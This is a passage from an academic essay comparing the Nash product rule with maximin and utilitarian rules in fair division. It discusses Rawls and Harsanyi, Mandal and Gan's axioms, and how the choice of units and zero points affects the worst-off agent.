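In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only several months of life. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas the common-sense choice would be to give it to the patient who would benefit more.

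The Nash rule doesn't follow Harsanyi's common sense either. Suppose the drug would give the healthy patient 40 more years and the cancer patient half a year, and the doctor can decide by lottery.

| Rule | Chance that the healthy patient gets the drug | Healthy patient's expected years | Cancer patient's expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Nash | 50% | 20 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 1.2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

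Maximin gives up almost all of the healthy patient's expected gain to provide the cancer patient with another quarter of a year, but the Nash rule gives up half of it for the first quarter.

In Harsanyi's own model, people choose as if they had an equal chance of being each member of society and maximise expected utility, which amounts to maximising average utility. In the near-worst case with ten agents, the average is 0.9 if the policy always plays a, 0.81 under the Nash policy and 0.01 under maximin. The argument counts strongly against maximin, but following it would mean always playing a, which gives agent 1 nothing.

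The Nash rule would follow from Harsanyi's model if people maximised the average logarithm of the agents' values. Harsanyi's account of utility rules out taking the logarithm. He takes a person's utilities, inferred from choices under risk, to express how important each outcome is to that person. The utilities therefore already reflect how much low outcomes matter, and taking logarithms would count this a second time.

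Rawls recommended maximin only for some risky choices. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) lists three features of situations where maximin is plausible: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

The ten-agent example lacks the second feature if its values measure how much outcomes matter to people, because 0.9 is then far better than 0.01. Rawls, however, measures people's prospects by an index of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than by satisfaction. People might care little about gaining these goods beyond a decent minimum, so his argument supports maximin for such goods more readily than for the values in the loss ratio.

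Rawls also considers an objection based on the following choice, where K can be any whole number:

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | K |
| Option 2 | 1/K | 1 |

Maximin always selects option 2, however large K is. If the two columns are the values of two agents and the decision-maker can't mix options, the Nash rule makes the same choice, because the product under option 1 is zero. With mixing and K = 100, the Nash policy gives the agents about 0.005 and 50, while maximin gives them 0.01 and 1. Mixing therefore lets the Nash rule give the second agent about 50 times its maximin value, while the first agent loses just under half of its own.

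Rawls replies that the difference principle is not meant for "such abstract possibilities". He expects equal liberties, fair opportunities and a competitive economy to prevent such extremes. But ruling out extremes also protects the worst-off agent under the Nash rule. If no agent ever has more than ten times as much as another, the loss ratio for ten agents is at most 5.3 (see the third section). Under the same limit, maximin lowers any other agent's value by a factor of at most 10 compared with the Nash rule. So neither side can dismiss the extreme cases against its own rule as unrealistic and still use those against the other rule.

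Rawls's later paper *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and offers reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. The New York example therefore doesn't refute the standard of fairness. Rawls also replied to the medical example, in words quoted by Harsanyi, that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", and it isn't meant to settle how a doctor should treat patients.

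Harsanyi found this reply inept. A health service must decide whether to treat hundreds of thousands of patients according to how much they would benefit or how ill they are, so the same conflict arises on a large scale. He asked how many people there must be before one moral principle replaces another.

Rawls could answer that he meant the difference principle to apply to the basic institutions of society, however many people a single decision affects. That would preserve his theory but weaken it as an objection to the Nash rule in many practical problems. On Rawls's own account, the principle doesn't settle how to assign landing slots or donated organs, so someone who wants to use maximin there needs a separate argument.

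Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation in areas such as income taxation, where it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that their disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not from a technical mistake about decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. Either side can use a limit on the loss ratio to see how much the worst-off agent may lose, but not to show which ideal is right.

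### Four axioms that single out the product

Mandal and Gan defend the Nash rule by a different route. They propose four requirements, or axioms, for any measure that ranks policies by fairness:

- Pareto optimality: a policy ranks above another if it gives at least one agent more and no agent less.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's values under them.
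- Anonymity: swapping the agents' labels changes nothing.
- Continuity: if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ranks level with it.

They prove that if at least four actions are available in every state, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies exactly as the product does. The proof first uses continuity to match each list of values with a list in which everyone gets the same amount. By the independence axiom, multiplying any agent's values by a constant can't change the ranking. A theorem by Dale Osborne then leaves only products in which each agent's value may have its own exponent, and anonymity makes the exponents equal. The proof uses four actions because it compares two lists of values with two lists in which everyone gets the same amount, one high and one low.

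All of this assumes that every agent's value is positive. If one agent gets nothing, the product is zero however much the others gain, so maximising it does not guarantee Pareto optimality.

Maximin fails Pareto optimality even with positive values. Suppose one action gives two agents (1, 1) and another gives them (1, 2). The smallest value is 1 either way, so maximin treats the actions as equally good. Leximin fixes this by breaking ties according to the value of the next-worst-off agent. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured this version where a more specific principle is needed.

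But leximin fails continuity. It ranks (1, 3) below (2, 2) and above (1, 1), so continuity would require some mixture of (2, 2) and (1, 1) to rank level with (1, 3). None does, because every mixture gives both agents the same amount, which ranks above (1, 3) if it is more than 1 and below (1, 3) if it is exactly 1. Endriss (2010) makes the related point in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that no numerical welfare function can represent leximin. The failure of continuity seems a minor defect in a rule that otherwise makes sensible choices.

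The independence axiom is the more serious obstacle for maximin. In Mandal and Gan's example, agent 1 gets 1 from action a and nothing from action b, while agent 2 gets 1/4 from a and 3/4 from b. Mandal and Gan compare two policies before and after multiplying agent 2's values by four.

| | a half of the time | a three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Agent 2, original values | 0.5 | 0.375 |
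| Agent 2, values multiplied by four | 2 | 1.5 |
| Smallest value, before and after | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.375, then 0.75 |
| Product, before and after | 0.25, then 1 | 0.281, then 1.125 |

The first policy ranks higher under maximin before the change, and the second ranks higher afterwards. The second policy has the larger Nash product both times. The leximin ranking reverses just as the maximin ranking does, so leximin's tie-break doesn't help.

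### Does the independence axiom assume the answer?

Mandal and Gan's axiom is stricter than its name suggests. In Nash's bargaining problem, independence means that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. Maximin satisfies that condition when the units are fixed, because the option with the largest minimum still has it after other options are removed. Mandal and Gan's axiom also prevents the ranking from depending on how one agent's values compare with another's.

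Finding the worst-off agent requires such comparisons, so the axiom excludes maximin without considering how much priority the worst-off deserve. It excludes the sum rule for the same reason. Using the axiom against someone who believes that the values are comparable begs the question.

The axiom is far more persuasive if comparisons between people are impossible. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) explains that, under mild conditions, the kinds of comparison we can make between individuals determine which welfare functions are admissible. Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons are meaningful. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Kenneth Arrow's 1951 view that they are not with Harsanyi's 1955 argument for them.

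The theorem supports the Nash rule most strongly where the objection from the worst-off agent doesn't arise. The axiom is reasonable if Arrow is right, but then "the worst-off agent" has no meaning, so the loss ratio can't count against the rule. If Harsanyi is right, the loss ratio makes sense, but the axiom discards information that matters.

An institution can still have practical reasons to ignore a common unit. The agents may disagree about what the unit is, or gain by misreporting how much they care. These reasons support the axiom as a policy for particular institutions, and they have to outweigh whatever the worst-off agent loses.

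Other invariance requirements favour other rules. Endriss explains that, under some further conditions, the sum is the only rule that doesn't depend on where each agent's zero is. Maximin's ranking, unlike the sum's, stays the same when any increasing transformation is applied equally to everyone's values, because it depends only on who has more. The choice of rule therefore depends largely on which changes in measurement should not matter.

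### The choice of units

When policies can be mixed and the Nash policy gives everyone a positive value, units can always be chosen so that the worst-off agent loses nothing. These are the units from Nash's proof, in which the Nash policy gives everyone 1. With n agents, the values under any other policy then add up to at most n, so the smallest is at most 1. The Nash policy therefore maximises both the smallest value and the sum in these units.

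Whether the worst-off agent loses anything under the Nash rule therefore depends on which units are right. In the ten-agent example, the units that remove the loss count each unit of agent 1's value as 891 units of anyone else's. That ratio would be absurd if the values were life-years, but nobody could call it wrong if they were scores that each agent had reported on a private scale.

Harsanyi thought we can often find the right units, at least roughly. The same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so a person can estimate how satisfied they would be with someone else's circumstances, tastes and history. People already make such judgements when they decide which friend most needs their time. The estimates may be wrong, but Harsanyi saw no reason to call them meaningless.

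Giving everyone the same highest and lowest possible utility is not a neutral way to avoid these judgements. Rawls criticised that method, and Harsanyi agreed that using it in moral philosophy would require arbitrary and implausible assumptions. The smaller limit of n²/(2n − 1), which applies when utilities are scaled this way, is therefore reassuring only if we have an independent reason to treat every agent's best outcome as equally good.

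### The choice of zero

Moving one agent's zero can change the Nash policy, as the first section showed, and that agent can lose a lot as a result. Adding 10 to agent 1's values in the two-action example makes A give (11, 10) and B give (14, 4), so the Nash policy always plays A. In the original units, agent 1 now gets 1 instead of 3. Maximin would give it 4, so the ratio is 4 even though there are only two agents.

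The theorem still holds for the new values, since agent 1 has 11 and could have at most 14. Whether agent 1 has a complaint depends on what the extra 10 represents. If it is wealth that agent 1 already owns, agent 1 is no longer badly off, and maximin would also choose A. If it is only a measurement error, agent 1 loses most of its value under the Nash rule because of that error. Adding only 4 would have been enough to cause this loss.

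In bargaining, each agent's zero is what it would get without an agreement. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies how to train language models on the preferences of several parties, describes this as an objective notion of zero utility. But this choice of zero favours agents who have good alternatives. Suppose agent 1 would get nothing without an agreement and agent 2 would get 4. The Nash rule then maximises V₁ × (V₂ − 4), so it plays A two thirds of the time and gives agent 1 a value of 2 and agent 2 a value of 8. Agent 2's alternative has reduced agent 1's value from 3 to 2, which is half of what maximin would secure.

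Rawls rejected this kind of advantage as a basis for justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his view that fair conditions for agreement must eliminate bargaining advantages that have built up through history. Rawls also dismissed the principle "to persons according to their threat advantage". A defender of the Nash rule can avoid this objection by setting each agent's zero at the same level of deprivation instead. That requires comparing the agents' levels of well-being, though their units can still differ.
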